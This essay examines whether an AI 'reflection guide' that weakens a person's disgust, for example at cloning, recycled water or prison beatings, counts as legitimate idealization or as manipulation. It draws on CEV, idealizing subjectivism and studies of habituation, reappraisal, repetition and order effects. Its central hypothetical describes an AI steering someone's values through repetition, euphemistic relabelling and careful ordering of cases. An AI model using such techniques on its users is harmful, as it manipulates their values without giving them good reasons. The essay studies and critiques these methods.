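# When AI-guided reflection reduces disgust: telling idealization from manipulation

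## What is the question, and what does a reader need to know first?

Several proposals for advanced artificial intelligence would have a system act on the values people would hold after careful reflection, rather than the values they hold now. A specified improvement to a person's knowledge, reasoning or character is usually called idealization, and extrapolation means working out what the person would value after it. Disgust is a hard case for these proposals because many things besides good reasons can weaken it. Repeated contact can reduce it, a new description of the same object can remove it, and the order in which a person encounters cases and arguments may also matter. An AI system that guides someone's reflection could therefore remove their disgust without showing that it was mistaken.

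Suppose a woman finds the idea of human cloning revolting. For six weeks she spends an hour each evening with an AI guide, a system that chooses what she sees, hears and considers while she reflects. The guide teaches her the biology, including that a clone would be an ordinary baby with the same genes as someone else. It plays her interviews with infertile couples. It starts to say "later-born twin" where she had said "clone". It leads her in small steps from in vitro fertilization, which she has never minded, to the case she minded most. By the end the idea no longer revolts her, and she says she has thought it through.

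Perhaps she has. She may have begun with a false picture, of copies grown to order, and stopped feeling revulsion once that picture was corrected. But she may only have heard the word and seen the photographs so often that they stopped affecting her, in which case six weeks of photographs without any information would have had the same effect. She would describe the change the same way in either case. Whether the six weeks count as reflection depends on how the change came about. One possible condition is that she saw good reasons and they moved her. Another is that she would approve of the guide's methods if she knew them. She could meet either condition without meeting the other.

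### Three test cases

The success of guided reflection cannot be measured by whether a person ends up less disgusted. Three cases of revulsion show why, and any standard for guided reflection has to account for all three.

Disgust at purified wastewater is the easy case. Cities can treat sewage until it meets drinking-water standards, but some people still cannot bring themselves to drink it. Fay and Grantham (2026), in *2026 Potable Water Reuse Survey*, surveyed 450 residents of two Florida counties in May 2026, during a long drought, and 54% agreed with drinking recycled water piped to them straight from advanced treatment. Some of the reluctance was doubt about safety, since 28% did not believe that further treatment could make reclaimed water safe to drink. The relevant disgust is that of a person who accepts that the water is clean but still won't drink it. This disgust doesn't protect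 her from anything, and most readers would be glad to be rid of it.

In the same survey, Fay and Grantham gave people definitions and a series of supporting statements, then asked them to reconsider, and 70% said they would support this kind of reuse in their community. The sixteen-point rise from the earlier result may not measure a change of mind, because the earlier question was about drinking the water and the later one was about supporting its use locally, and a person may well vote for a plant whose water she would rather not drink.

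The disputed case is human reproductive cloning, which means making a child with nearly the same genes as another person. The dispute is mostly among people who debate such questions, while most Americans think cloning humans is wrong. In a May 2026 Gallup poll, 86% called it morally wrong and 9% called it acceptable, close to the 88% and 7% of 2001. *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*, Gallup's report on the poll, shows cloning humans and extramarital affairs at the bottom of a list of 20 behaviors, with similarly low acceptance of cloning in both parties.

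Opinion on cloning looks less settled when people read an explanation before answering. May (2016), in *Emotional Reactions to Human Reproductive Cloning*, described the procedure to 226 Americans recruited online and had them respond on a seven-point scale. 47% leaned toward calling it immoral, 37% leaned the other way, and 16% chose the midpoint. May suggests that the explanation dispelled myths about mindless clones bred for their organs, and that the midpoint gave unsure participants an option. The difference from Gallup's results may also reflect the online sample. Whatever the right figure, whether a reader would call the loss of this revulsion a corruption or a cure depends on whether they think cloning violates human dignity or is harmless.

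The third example of revulsion is a prison guard who feels sick at the thought of beating prisoners, as his colleagues do and expect him to do. This is a thought experiment, but a realistic one, because the job itself might wear away his disgust without any AI. Almost everyone would want him to keep it. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, an essay against human cloning, the physician and bioethicist Kass (1998) describes the general danger with a line from Dostoyevsky's Raskolnikov: "man gets used to everything".

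Kass does not think that getting used to things is always a loss. *Reasons, Reflection, and Repugnance* (McConnell and Kennett, 2016) quotes a later passage in which he accepts that surgery requires overcoming a repugnance at cutting into a body, to protect that body from something worse. A surgeon and a guard may both grow used to injuring people through much the same repetition. If an AI guide's designers measured success only by the fall in disgust, they would have to rate the two cases as equally successful.

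### Disgust and the moral verdict

Disgust (here also called revulsion) is the emotion of being repelled by something as foul or contaminating. Spoiled food and bodily waste commonly cause it, and so do things that have touched them. People will refuse a glass of juice after a dead cockroach has been briefly dipped in it, even if the cockroach was sterilized. This is why people find it so hard to accept treated wastewater, which no longer contains waste but once did.

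A moral verdict is the judgment that an act is wrong or permissible. It is distinct from disgust, since someone can gag at recycled water without thinking that drinking it is wrong. But the two often occur together, and everyday speech confuses them, as when someone calls a tax scheme disgusting.

In May's survey, many people who condemned cloning did not report disgust. Only 31% of all participants picked "disgust or repugnance" from a list of negative emotions, compared with 59% of the 107 who condemned cloning. These percentages imply that about 44 people condemned cloning without reporting disgust, while only about seven reported disgust without condemning it. This difference has two possible explanations. Disgust at cloning may nearly always come with condemnation. Or, as May warns, some people may tick "disgust" merely to signal disapproval, in which case the numbers are weak evidence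 about the emotion.

The difference affects what a guide can do. If the verdict has its own support, the guard could lose his nausea and still believe that the beatings are wrong, and he might still refuse to take part. If the verdict rests on the feeling alone, removing the feeling also removes the verdict. Studies of what psychologists call moral dumbfounding suggest that some verdicts do rest on feeling alone. As McConnell and Kennett describe them, people read a harmless but taboo-breaking story, such as one about consensual incest between siblings, and keep calling the act wrong after every reason they offered turns out not to apply. Kennett has elsewhere interpreted the finding differently, so it does not establish that the verdict depended on the feeling.

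Whether it matters if disgust fades depends partly on whether disgust is evidence that something is wrong. Kass concedes that "revulsion is not an argument", but holds that in crucial cases it is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom", and that the burden of proof falls on those who would dismiss a widespread repugnance. McConnell and Kennett reply that disgust is unreliable because irrelevant things such as a filthy desk may intensify it, people differ in what sets it off, and majorities once felt it at interracial marriage. How much weight disgust deserves as evidence is a separate question, but an AI guide that simply erases the feeling treats it as deserving none.

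### What a person would value after idealization

Many of these proposals are based on a philosophical view called idealizing subjectivism. Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* defines it as the view that X is intrinsically valuable relative to a person A if and only if, and because, A would have certain evaluative attitudes (such as desires, judgments or commitments) toward X after some idealization procedure. "Relative to A" means that the value gives A reasons to act, but perhaps gives nobody else any.

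Without the words "and because", the definition would also fit someone who believes that beating prisoners is wrong whatever anyone thinks, and that an ideally informed guard would detect this fact. The idealizing subjectivist denies that there is any such independent fact, and holds that the idealized guard's attitudes make the beatings bad, relative to him. On this view, nobody can check the idealization procedure by comparing its output with an independent set of true values, which makes the choice of procedure more important.

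Carlsmith lists many candidates, including full information, vivid imaginative acquaintance with the facts, the removal of biases, and the removal of attitudes that the person does not endorse. In one of his examples, Denny is about to buy a grand piano but would give the money to a malaria charity if he vividly pictured the lives it could save. In another, Harriet feels a sadistic wish for a co-worker to suffer and wishes she did not feel it. Some procedures, such as brainwashing or a blow to the head, are clearly unacceptable. For human beings, though, we can't rule them out by requiring that a procedure leave the person's values unchanged, because on this view people's present attitudes are confused, and their values, in the sense that matters, are whatever the right procedure would make of those attitudes.

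In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) turned a related idea into a goal for a machine. His proposal, abbreviated CEV, is that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want under a set of improved conditions. Because CEV is a proposal about what to build, a person could accept it without accepting any theory of what value is. Yudkowsky gave the conditions in one sentence, "in poetic terms", and then explained each clause.

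"Knew more" deals with mistakes of fact. If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, then in a clear sense Fred wants box B. "Thought faster" deals with conclusions a person would reach with more time or a better brain. Someone planning to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, see a simpler way and prefer it. "Were more the people we wished we were" adds people's wishes about their own character. "Had grown up farther together" adds the influence of other people, since Yudkowsky does not want to extrapolate the person Fred would become if he made all his decisions alone in a padded cell.

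The remaining clauses govern what the AI does with the results. It acts "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges", and leaves options open where humanity's course depends on decisions not yet made. It acts where wishes "cohere rather than interfere", so unlike in a majority vote, a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled preference of 60%. "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" lets people exclude any of their own desires that they would not want counted. "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" allows the procedure to rewrite or replace itself.

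For many revulsions, the clauses about the improved person all support the same conclusion. The reluctant water drinker would learn that the water is clean, and she already wishes she were less squeamish. Yudkowsky's example of an unwanted emotion is similar. Fred plans to kill Steve and says it is because Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred, he would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as something Fred wants in the relevant sense.

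The guard's case is the reverse of Fred's, because the guard endorses his revulsion at the beatings. Suppose his guide takes "knew more" seriously and gives him all the information there is, including the medical details of each beating, how the injuries heal, what the prisoner had done, and hundreds of hours of footage. Somewhere in those hours he loses his revulsion, though no fact he learned was a reason to beat anyone. An extrapolation that gives most weight to "knew more" may then produce a guard who is fully informed and unmoved, while one that gives most weight to "were more the people we wished we were" produces a guard who still feels revulsion, because that is the man he wants to be.

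Dry facts can be conveyed without footage, but the kind of vivid acquaintance that changes Denny's mind is harder to separate from exposure. The clause about extrapolating as people wish offers a better answer, because the guard could use it to forbid any process that deadens him. Yudkowsky has the AI ask what Fred wanted included before it asks what the extrapolated Fred wants, so the guard's wishes on the first day would count. But the wishes of the woman who hates cloning would count too. If she agrees with Kass that "shallow are the souls that have forgotten how to shudder", she can protect her revulsion on the first evening, along with her false picture of cloning.

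### Legitimacy and uniqueness

Two questions are easy to confuse. One is whether a particular change in a particular person is legitimate. A value change is legitimate when the process that produced it gives no ground for complaint, whatever the new value is. It is engineered when the guide aimed for that result and achieved it by means that do not depend on the person seeing good reasons for it. The entry on extrapolated volition at LessWrong, an online forum, draws a related distinction between "valid arguments" and "arguments that merely change our minds", and mentions spiral patterns of pixels that might in effect hack a brain. Carlsmith imagines a harder case, a novel free of falsehoods and logical errors that regularly turns altruists into egoists. Anyone who read it would afterwards call the change an insight, but an altruist who has not read it may call it brainwashing.

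Uniqueness is the question of whether all legitimate routes lead to the same values. Yudkowsky did not assume that they would. He gave the example of Fred, a hunter-gatherer who would need years of education before he could write the code of an AI, and expected that different possible versions of Fred would probably write different code. He used the word "spread" for unpredictability in an extrapolation.

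An extrapolation can pass either test and fail the other. A drug that abolished disgust at cloning in everyone who took it would produce the same answer every time, but no one would call that reflection. The woman from the opening scene, meanwhile, might end up at ease with cloning if she heard a set of honest arguments in one order, and opposed to it if she heard them in another. Neither order would give her grounds for complaint. But "what she would want on reflection" would then have no single answer, and the guide, which has to start somewhere, would settle her view of cloning by choosing where to start.

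## How do exposure and reframing weaken disgust, and does moral judgment follow?

Besides teaching biology and choosing where to start, the guide in the cloning example brought the woman back to the same material evening after evening and gave her new words to describe it. Psychologists have studied both techniques, often for reasons unrelated to ethics, and they know more about how disgust weakens than about what happens to the moral judgment afterwards.

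### Habituation and extinction

Habituation is the weakening of a reaction through repeated contact with what causes it. New parents gag less at nappies in the second month than in the first. The earliest contacts usually have the largest effect, and the reaction can return after a break or in a new place.

Extinction also takes repeated contact, but unlike habituation, it requires a change in what a person believes. She has to learn that something she expected does not happen. For example, someone who fell ill after eating oysters may come to expect sickness from them. If she eats them several times and stays well, the expectation fades.

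Therapists use both exposure and reframing to treat phobias. During exposure, the patient approaches the feared thing in small steps and stays near it until the reaction subsides. The AI guide's progression from in vitro fertilization to cloning resembles this gradual approach, although presenting cases in sequence may also affect judgment for reasons unrelated to habituation.

Exposure reduces disgust less readily than fear. Clinicians see this in people with contamination fears, a common form of obsessive-compulsive disorder, who may stop expecting a doorknob to make them ill but still find it disgusting. The likely reason is that fear concerns something that might happen, so an uneventful hour beside a spider contradicts it. Disgust often concerns what a thing is or what has touched it, and an uneventful hour doesn't change that. The reluctant water drinker already accepts that the water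 is clean, so there is no false prediction for experience to correct. Eye-tracking experiments show a similar difference between the two emotions. People soon stop looking away from frightening pictures but keep looking away from disgusting ones, even when experimenters pay them to look.

Disgust can still weaken, though the change tends not to spread far beyond what the person practised on. Rozin (2008), in *Hedonic “adaptation”*, describes two studies of people with spider phobia, which involves disgust as well as fear. Smits, Telch and Randall gave patients thirty minutes of graded exposure to a live spider. De Jong, Andrea and Muris used eye movement desensitization, in which patients recall what frightens them while following a moving object with their eyes. Patients in both studies found spiders less disgusting afterwards, but their scores on a general scale of disgust at food and contamination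 did not change.

### Medical students and cadavers

Rozin's study followed first-year medical students at the University of Pennsylvania through two to three months of dissecting a cadaver. Students filled in an anonymous questionnaire a few days before they began and again within a few days of finishing. Rozin could match the before and after questionnaires for 47 students from a class of about 150.

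The questionnaire included the Disgust Scale, which has 32 items in four groups of eight: food, animals and body products; sex; contact with other people; and death and injuries that break the body's surface. Students answered each item from 1 to 4, so each group's score ranges from 8 to 32. They also rated their discomfort in seven situations from 0 to 100.

Average discomfort at touching a preserved dead body fell from 32 to 16, and the death and injury score fell from 17.4 to 15.5. To compare studies that use different scales, psychologists often divide the average change by the standard deviation of the individual changes, a ratio written as *d*z. Rozin's figures imply a *d*z of about 0.6 for the preserved body and 0.7 for the death and injury score, usually considered medium-sized effects.

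The change hardly spread to other items. Discomfort at touching a body still warm after death went from 44 to 49, a rise that could be due to chance, and none of the other three groups of items changed significantly. A guide's exposures might have equally narrow effects. After hundreds of hours of footage, the prison guard might feel no disgust at footage but still be sickened by a beating in front of him.

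Rozin had no comparison group of students who spent those months on something else, and he measured students' self-reports rather than their behavior. Some of the calm that people attribute to working with bodies was probably already there when the workers chose the job. Before touching a cadaver, Rozin's students already scored lower on the Disgust Scale than a group of undergraduates at the University of Virginia, and the gap was widest for death and injury. Emergency physicians also have low disgust scores, but their scores are unrelated to how many disgusting incidents they have encountered.

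The dissection course also mixed habituation with learning. A student who has spent months with an embalmed body knows from experience that touching it is harmless. She has learned much less about the newly dead, who may carry infections that embalming would have destroyed. Rozin similarly remarks that learning that one kind of thing is harmless gives a person little information about other kinds. The narrowness of the change is therefore consistent with both habituation and a sensible conclusion drawn from limited experience.

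None of this involved a change in moral judgment, because the students had enrolled in a course that required dissection and presumably thought it permissible from the start. To find out whether people judge an act less harshly as their disgust fades, researchers need to study acts that people condemn.

### Repetition without new information

Repeated exposure doesn't always provide new information. Someone who drinks recycled water every day for a month and stays well gets a little more evidence each day that the treatment plant works, but rereading the same laboratory report every day would give her no new evidence after the first reading. This difference matters for Richard Brandt's proposal to test whether a desire is rational by seeing whether it survives repeated, vivid exposure to the facts, because the desire might disappear due to the repetition rather than the facts.

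The clearest evidence about repetition alone comes from *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022), which reports seven experiments with 3,301 participants of 55 nationalities. Participants rated an act as less unethical and less deserving of punishment when they had read the same description before. The descriptions covered business misconduct, the sharing of fake news, everyday wrongdoing, and violations of the "moral foundations", a list of basic moral concerns that usually includes purity.

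Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, spread the readings over 15 days of ordinary life, rather than the few minutes typical in the laboratory. They texted 607 American adults five news headlines a day. These included eight false reports of corporate wrongdoing, such as one about a flight attendant who slapped a crying baby, and some of the eight arrived far more often than others. On the sixteenth day, participants rated the eight reports and eight new ones on how unethical and unusual each act was, how angry it made them, and how true the report seemed. The researchers varied which headlines each participant saw repeatedly, so the results do not depend on some headlines describing worse acts.

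On a scale from 0 to 100, the repeated acts averaged 79.4 for being unethical and the new ones 80.9. That gives a *d*z of 0.12, about half of what Effron had found in the laboratory with similar headlines. The ratings also fell further as the number of views grew, roughly according to the formula

rating = 80.8 − 0.80 × ln(number of views),

where ln is the natural logarithm and the final survey counts as a view. Every doubling of the views takes off about 0.55 points, whether the reader goes from one view to two or from eight to sixteen. Sixteen views take off about 2.2 points in total. If the curve continued for ever, which nobody has tested, an average participant would have to read a headline tens of thousands of trillions of times to reach the midpoint of the scale.

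This kind of repetition clearly doesn't turn condemnation into approval, but it could sway someone who was nearly undecided, as some of May's participants were about cloning.

Pillai and colleagues had predicted that dulled anger would explain the effect. Repetition lowered anger by about 2.1 points, and each point of anger was associated with an increase of about 0.47 points on the unethical scale. Multiplying these figures, with a small statistical correction, attributes 0.97 points of the total 1.43-point fall to reduced anger, or roughly two thirds. Repeated acts also seemed a little less unusual, which accounted for another quarter of a point. The researchers acknowledge that this kind of analysis cannot prove cause. People may instead have felt less angry because they judged the act less harshly.

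Effron's earlier experiments give better evidence that repetition softens moral judgments by dulling emotion. When he instructed participants to base their judgments on reason rather than emotion, the repetition effect disappeared. If repetition had worked by convincing people that the acts were common or excusable, those beliefs should have affected participants who judged by reason too. Doubt about the reports can't explain the softening either, because repetition made the texting experiment's headlines, all of them false, seem truer. Their truth ratings rose from 47 to 51 on a 100-point scale.

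The emotion in the texting experiment was anger, however, and disgust may behave differently. Disgust fades less easily with exposure, so repeated descriptions might weaken it less and therefore change moral judgments less. But if a judgment is based on little besides disgust, even a modest reduction in disgust might change it more.

### When repetition carries information

A reader who sees many people sharing a report of wrongdoing may infer that the act is notorious and therefore judge it more harshly. Brady and Effron (2025), in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, tested this in five preregistered experiments with 3,939 participants. Participants saw some reports of corporate wrongdoing three times, each time from a different news outlet or person. Repetition still softened condemnation in most of the experiments that measured the overall effect. In another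 experiment, each repeated report appeared with a display of over a million negative reactions. Repetition still dulled participants' feelings, but it no longer reduced their condemnation.

That result shows that a moral judgment need not soften as the feeling behind it fades if something else supports it. Here the support was the knowledge that other people were outraged, which may or may not be a good reason. The prison guard's colleagues beat prisoners and expect him to join in, so their influence would add to the effect of his fading nausea. He would also come to see beatings as usual, which in the texting experiment went with milder judgments. And he would be taking part himself, whereas the participants only read about strangers. Months in such a prison may well affect him more than the experiments suggest.

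Brady and Effron describe two of the five experiments, both with British participants, in their paper's online supplement. In one, they removed all questions about emotion, in case those questions had been prompting people to consult their feelings, and condemnation still fell after repetition. In the other, they told half of the participants to imagine that their ratings would appear on social media. They expected this to weaken or remove the effect, but repetition softened judgments in both groups.

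Most of this work comes from Effron and his collaborators. An independent Italian team, Mattavelli, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), tested whether repetition also softens moral judgment of stereotypes in *True and Moral by Repetition*. They showed 90 Americans flattering stereotypes, such as "Italians are family-oriented", for two seconds each. Participants then rated how wrong it would be to apply each stereotype to someone new from the group. Their ratings averaged 42.1 out of 100 for stereotypes they had already seen and 44.2 for the others. These data were about 2.4 times as likely if repetition softens judgment as if it does not, which is weak evidence. The study is useful mainly because it comes from different researchers using different material.

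| Experiment | Participants | What participants met again | Fall in wrongness, out of 100 | *d*z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effron, two laboratory experiments | 1,261 | Corporate wrongdoing | About 3 | 0.25 |
| Pillai and colleagues | 607 | Corporate wrongdoing, by text over 15 days | 1.4 | 0.12 |
| Brady and Effron, first supplementary experiment | 1,003 | Corporate wrongdoing, from several news outlets | 1.9 | 0.11 |
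| Brady and Effron, second supplementary experiment | 807 | Corporate wrongdoing, from several social-media users | 3.1 | 0.15 |
| Mattavelli and colleagues | 90 | Positive stereotypes | 2.1 | 0.27 |

All of these effects are small compared with the 0.6 and 0.7 in Rozin's study of cadavers. The comparison is uneven, because the medical students had months of physical contact with cadavers, while most of the other participants read a few lines of text. Still, the difference is consistent with the idea that disgust can weaken considerably before moral judgment changes much.

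### Reappraisal

Exposure weakens disgust by wearing down the reaction, while reappraisal weakens it by changing how a person interprets what she sees. For example, a medical student watching her first operation looks at the incision, takes it to be a wound, and feels revulsion. She could look away, which changes what she sees, or keep a straight face, which hides the revulsion without reducing it much. To reappraise, she keeps looking at the incision but thinks of it as the way to a tumour, which weakens the revulsion or stops it from forming. She need not learn anything new to do this, since she knew about the tumour when she walked in.

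Rozin gives a more everyday example, which he calls reframing. Swimmers who suspect that small children urinate in the public pool can tell themselves that the ocean contains a little urine too, and that the pool is just a smaller ocean.

Feinberg, Willer and colleagues (2012), in *Liberating Reason From the Passions*, asked whether reappraisal changes moral judgment as well. They hypothesized that an emotional reaction produces a first moral intuition, and that reappraisal weakens the intuition's influence, leaving more room for deliberation. Across three studies, participants judged moral dilemmas about behaviour that most people would find disgusting. Those with a stronger tendency to reappraise made fewer judgments based on intuition. *How Do We Make Moral Judgments?*, a research summary from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that participants who reappraised the scenarios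 by thinking them through logically were less likely to judge by intuition.

As their title suggests, Feinberg and colleagues regard this as a gain for reason. That seems right when a disgusting act hurts nobody, as in the stories used to study moral dumbfounding. But detachment can also remove a feeling that a person ought to take seriously. If the guard learned to consider each beating as a technician would, he too would make fewer intuitive judgments, and nobody would call that an improvement. Counting intuitive judgments doesn't show how many of them were correct.

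Effron also told participants to judge by reason, but this seems to have had the opposite effect from reappraisal. It kept their condemnation from softening, whereas reappraisal led people away from an intuitive verdict. The two findings are compatible if reasoning mainly removes the influence of a feeling, whether that feeling makes judgment harsher or more lenient. Someone who reasons can go on condemning a company that hurts its customers after her anger has faded, because the company is still hurting them. If an act is disgusting but harmless, she may find no reason to condemn it.

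People also differ in how readily they reappraise. In *Gut Check*, a later paper on purity, Feinberg, Antonenko and colleagues (2013) proposed that disgust has less influence on the moral and political judgments of American liberals because liberals reappraise it more often than conservatives do. Their first study found that people who habitually reappraise disgust tend to be less conservative. This correlation alone can't show that reappraisal shapes people's politics. But if it does, an AI guide that taught everyone to reappraise disgust would also move conservatives toward liberals' views on purity, even if it never mentioned politics.

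### Recycled water and euphemism

Whether a reframing helps a person judge well depends partly on whether it gives her new information. If a water utility publishes tests showing that its recycled water meets drinking-water standards, a customer learns something relevant to whether the water is safe. If the utility calls the product "purified water" instead of "treated sewage", a customer who knows how the plant works learns nothing new. Both names are accurate, but "purified water" directs her attention to the water's present state rather than its past.

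The utility could also borrow Rozin's remark that most of the molecules in anyone's drinking water were once part of urine. This is true, and many customers may not know it, but it doesn't show whether the plant works. It is an appeal to consistency, because someone who drinks ordinary tap water can hardly refuse recycled water because of where it has been. Although she would still have to drink something, a customer could also become consistent by feeling disgusted at both.

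The Florida survey by Fay and Grantham suggests that facts about safety would not persuade everyone to drink the water. In the survey, 54% agreed to drink it and 28% doubted the treatment, so at least 18% neither agreed to drink the water nor doubted the treatment. Some of them were probably undecided. The others refused for reasons that more test results would not have addressed.

The higher figure later in the survey came after residents had read both definitions and supporting statements. Definitions add facts. Supporting statements may also add facts, but they direct attention to the advantages as well, so we can't tell which of these, the added facts or the attention to advantages, raised the figure, if either did. A better test would start with people who already accept that the water is safe, then give half of them the test results and the other half only the more pleasant name. If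 the name alone made people willing to drink the water, the change would not be due to new information.

Albert Bandura counted euphemistic labelling, or giving an act a pleasanter name, among the ways people do harm without feeling that they have broken their own standards. He called these moral disengagement. Soldiers speak of collateral damage when they have killed civilians, and the guard's superiors might call a beating "physical correction". The mechanism is the same as in the operating theatre, because a new description of an act changes the feeling it produces. Bandura also described advantageous comparison, in which people make their own conduct look better by comparing it with something worse. The swimmers' thought about the ocean has a similar form, although the swimmers are not excusing any harm.

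"Physical correction" leaves out the prisoner's injuries, which are the reason the act is wrong, while "purified water" leaves out the sewage, which no longer matters to whether someone should drink the water if the treatment works. One can check a reframing by putting the omitted detail back. If a person keeps her new attitude while considering both descriptions, it did not depend on the pleasant wording.

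Cloning is harder, because people disagree about which details matter. The guide's phrase "later-born twin" is accurate about the genes, and it corrects the idea that a clone is a copy grown to order. But it omits that someone chose to make a child with a particular person's genes, and that this person may also be raising the child. A supporter of cloning will regard that detail as incidental, while an opponent will say that it was the whole objection and that the guide talked the woman out of noticing it. Reminding her of the detail would show whether she stays at ease, but not whether the supporter or the opponent is right about its importance.

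### How much of the change reaches the verdict, and how long it lasts

Researchers disagree about how closely emotion and moral judgment are connected. *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment*, an essay in Emotion Researcher, describes a strong view, that emotion determines which acts people regard as moral matters at all. On weaker views, emotion only influences opinion, for example by making people condemn more strongly what they already think wrong. The repetition experiments fit the weaker views, since participants still condemned the acts when they felt somewhat less angry about them. But most of those acts had obvious victims, so there were obvious reasons to condemn them. The strong view is most plausible for taboos without victims, where a person may have little reason to object except revulsion, and the headlines about companies hardly test it there.

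The source of the disgust also matters. McConnell and Kennett argued that disgust is unreliable partly because something irrelevant, such as a filthy desk, can intensify it. Research on such influences has had trouble with replication. In one well-known experiment, people judged wrongdoing more leniently after researchers prompted them to think of cleanliness. Huang (2014) recounts that a direct replication with much larger samples did not find the effect. In an online experiment with 214 people, Huang found it only among those who put little effort into the task meant to make them think of cleanliness. This weakens McConnell and Kennett's case against disgust, at least on this point. It also suggests that a guide would have little success trying to change the woman's view of cloning through her surroundings. There is better evidence that moral judgments respond to feelings about the act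 itself, and repeated exposure and a new description change those feelings.

It is much less clear how long the effects last. Rozin measured disgust within days of the last dissection. In the texting experiment, the final rating came one to several days after the last text, depending on the headline. Neither study followed anyone for months. Pillai and colleagues note that dulled reactions can persist for days or longer, but that people can become sensitive again with time, especially in a new setting. A reappraisal presumably lasts as long as the person keeps to the new description, and she may lose it the first time a friend uses the old one.

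After six weeks of nightly sessions, the woman's revulsion would therefore probably be at its lowest if measured on the last evening. A second measurement after a month without the guide would be more informative. If her unease at cloning returned but her new opinion of it stayed, that would suggest the opinion rested on something other than the dulling, perhaps on the biology she had learned. If her old verdict returned along with the unease, the new opinion had probably depended on the sessions.

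## Does the order of cases and arguments change people's moral conclusions?

When the guide led the woman from in vitro fertilization to cloning, it chose both the cases and their order. An order effect is a difference in judgment caused only by the order in which people consider the same items. Researchers have found order effects in moral judgment many times, mostly with stories about killing one person to save several. The stories have little to do with disgust, but these studies provide the best evidence of how much order can change moral judgments.

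### Philosophers and the trolley problem

Most of the stories are versions of the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous. A runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, a bystander can flip a switch to divert it onto a side-track, where it will kill one person instead. In Push, she can save the five only by shoving someone into the boxcar's path. Most people think flipping the switch is acceptable and pushing is wrong.

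For years, researchers tested order effects almost entirely on people without philosophical training. That left room for the expertise defence, which holds that the failings of untrained people show nothing about the judgment of professional philosophers (Daily Nous, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*). Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, tested this defence by giving pairs of stories in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. Order affected all three groups to a similar degree. Of the philosophers who read Push before Switch, 73% gave both the same rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 54% of those who read Switch first.

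At the end, participants also answered a question about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means to a good end is worse than killing someone as a foreseen side effect. The doctrine would explain why pushing is worse than flipping the switch, because the boxcar stops only by hitting the man who is pushed, while the person on the side-track merely happens to be there. Schwitzgebel reports in a blog post, *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), that 62% of philosophers who had read Switch first supported the doctrine, but only 46% of those who had read Push first did.

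The gap grew when the researchers also varied the order of a second pair of stories, about moral luck. In these stories, two people do the same thing, such as driving drunk, but only one kills someone. When both pairs came in the order that encourages people to see a difference, 70% of philosophers endorsed double effect, compared with 28% when both came in the opposite order. Among those with a doctorate in philosophy and a specialization or competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%. Schwitzgebel concludes that philosophers' skill in such cases lies more in finding principles to justify verdicts they have already reached than in applying stable principles.

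### A second experiment, with time to reflect

The philosopher Regina Rini found these results puzzling because someone who has taught the trolley problem for years should remember what she thinks of it, and the order of two stories shouldn't affect her memory. Rini suggested that the philosophers who were swayed might never have formed a settled opinion.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), therefore asked participants whether they knew the cases and had held a stable opinion about them. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 94% of them with doctorates, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone read Switch and either Push or a new version called Drop, in which the bystander pulls a lever that drops a person into the boxcar's path. In Drop, as in Push, the bystander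 uses the victim as a means, but without physical contact. Ratings ran from 1, "extremely morally good", to 7, "extremely morally bad".

| Story | Average when read first | Average when read second | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | −0.3 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | −0.5 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | +1.0 |

Participants gave Push and Switch the same rating 45% of the time if Push came first, and 24% of the time if Switch came first. Because the order was random, this suggests that at least a fifth of participants would have changed whether they rated the two cases the same if they had read them in the opposite order. The figures don't show whether order affected anyone else, so it may have made no difference to most people.

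Order affected philosophers' ratings about as much as everyone else's, and the experiment was large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting even a small difference between the two groups. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who said they had a stable opinion or expertise on these specific questions. Depending on order, 26% or 56% of professors specializing in ethics gave both stories the same rating, compared with 42% or 52% of the other philosophers. The larger shift among ethicists may be due to chance, since the comparison included only 99 of them and the researchers compared many subgroups. Rini replied that people may be reluctant to call their own professional opinions unstable, so the question about stability may not have identified the philosophers whose opinions really were stable.

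The researchers also asked half of the participants to reflect by considering arguments on both sides and imagining variants of each story, and made them wait at least fifteen seconds before answering. These participants spent a median of 98 seconds on the first story, compared with 49 for the others. The instructions did affect their judgments, since they were less likely to rate the two stories the same (39% compared with 54%), but the order effect was no smaller.

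Reflection also made people judge Push and Drop more harshly, which doesn't fit the common idea that careful thinkers judge only by the number of lives saved. A more recent study, which Kara-Yakoubian (2025) describes for the psychology news site PsyPost, had a similar result. Thinking about the reasons for their choices made participants more sensitive to moral norms but didn't change their sensitivity to consequences.

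The effect on general principles, however, did not replicate. In the 2015 experiment, 59% of philosophers endorsed double effect after reading Switch first and 62% after reading it second. This difference could easily be chance, and it runs in the opposite direction from the earlier one. Schwitzgebel and Cushman note that the second experiment lacked the moral luck stories, included unrelated problems about disasters, and asked half the participants to reflect. Any of these differences might explain the failure, but until someone repeats the original design, the figures of 70% and 28% rest on one experiment.

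The choice of stories did affect whether people endorsed one principle. Of the philosophers who had read Drop, 32% said that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming them in a less personal way, compared with 22% of those who had read Push. An AI guide might therefore influence a person's principles more by choosing the cases than by ordering them.

### Why Push changes Switch more than Switch changes Push

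Judgments of Switch moved three times as far as judgments of Push. Reading Push first also moved the average for Switch from mildly good to mildly bad, whereas Push stayed bad in either order. *Order effects in moral judgment* (Wiegmann et al., 2012) had already reported this pattern and argued that order changes judgments only of acts that people normally accept, and only when an act they reject comes immediately before. The asymmetry is clear, but the small shift in Push suggests that order can also slightly change judgments of acts people normally reject.

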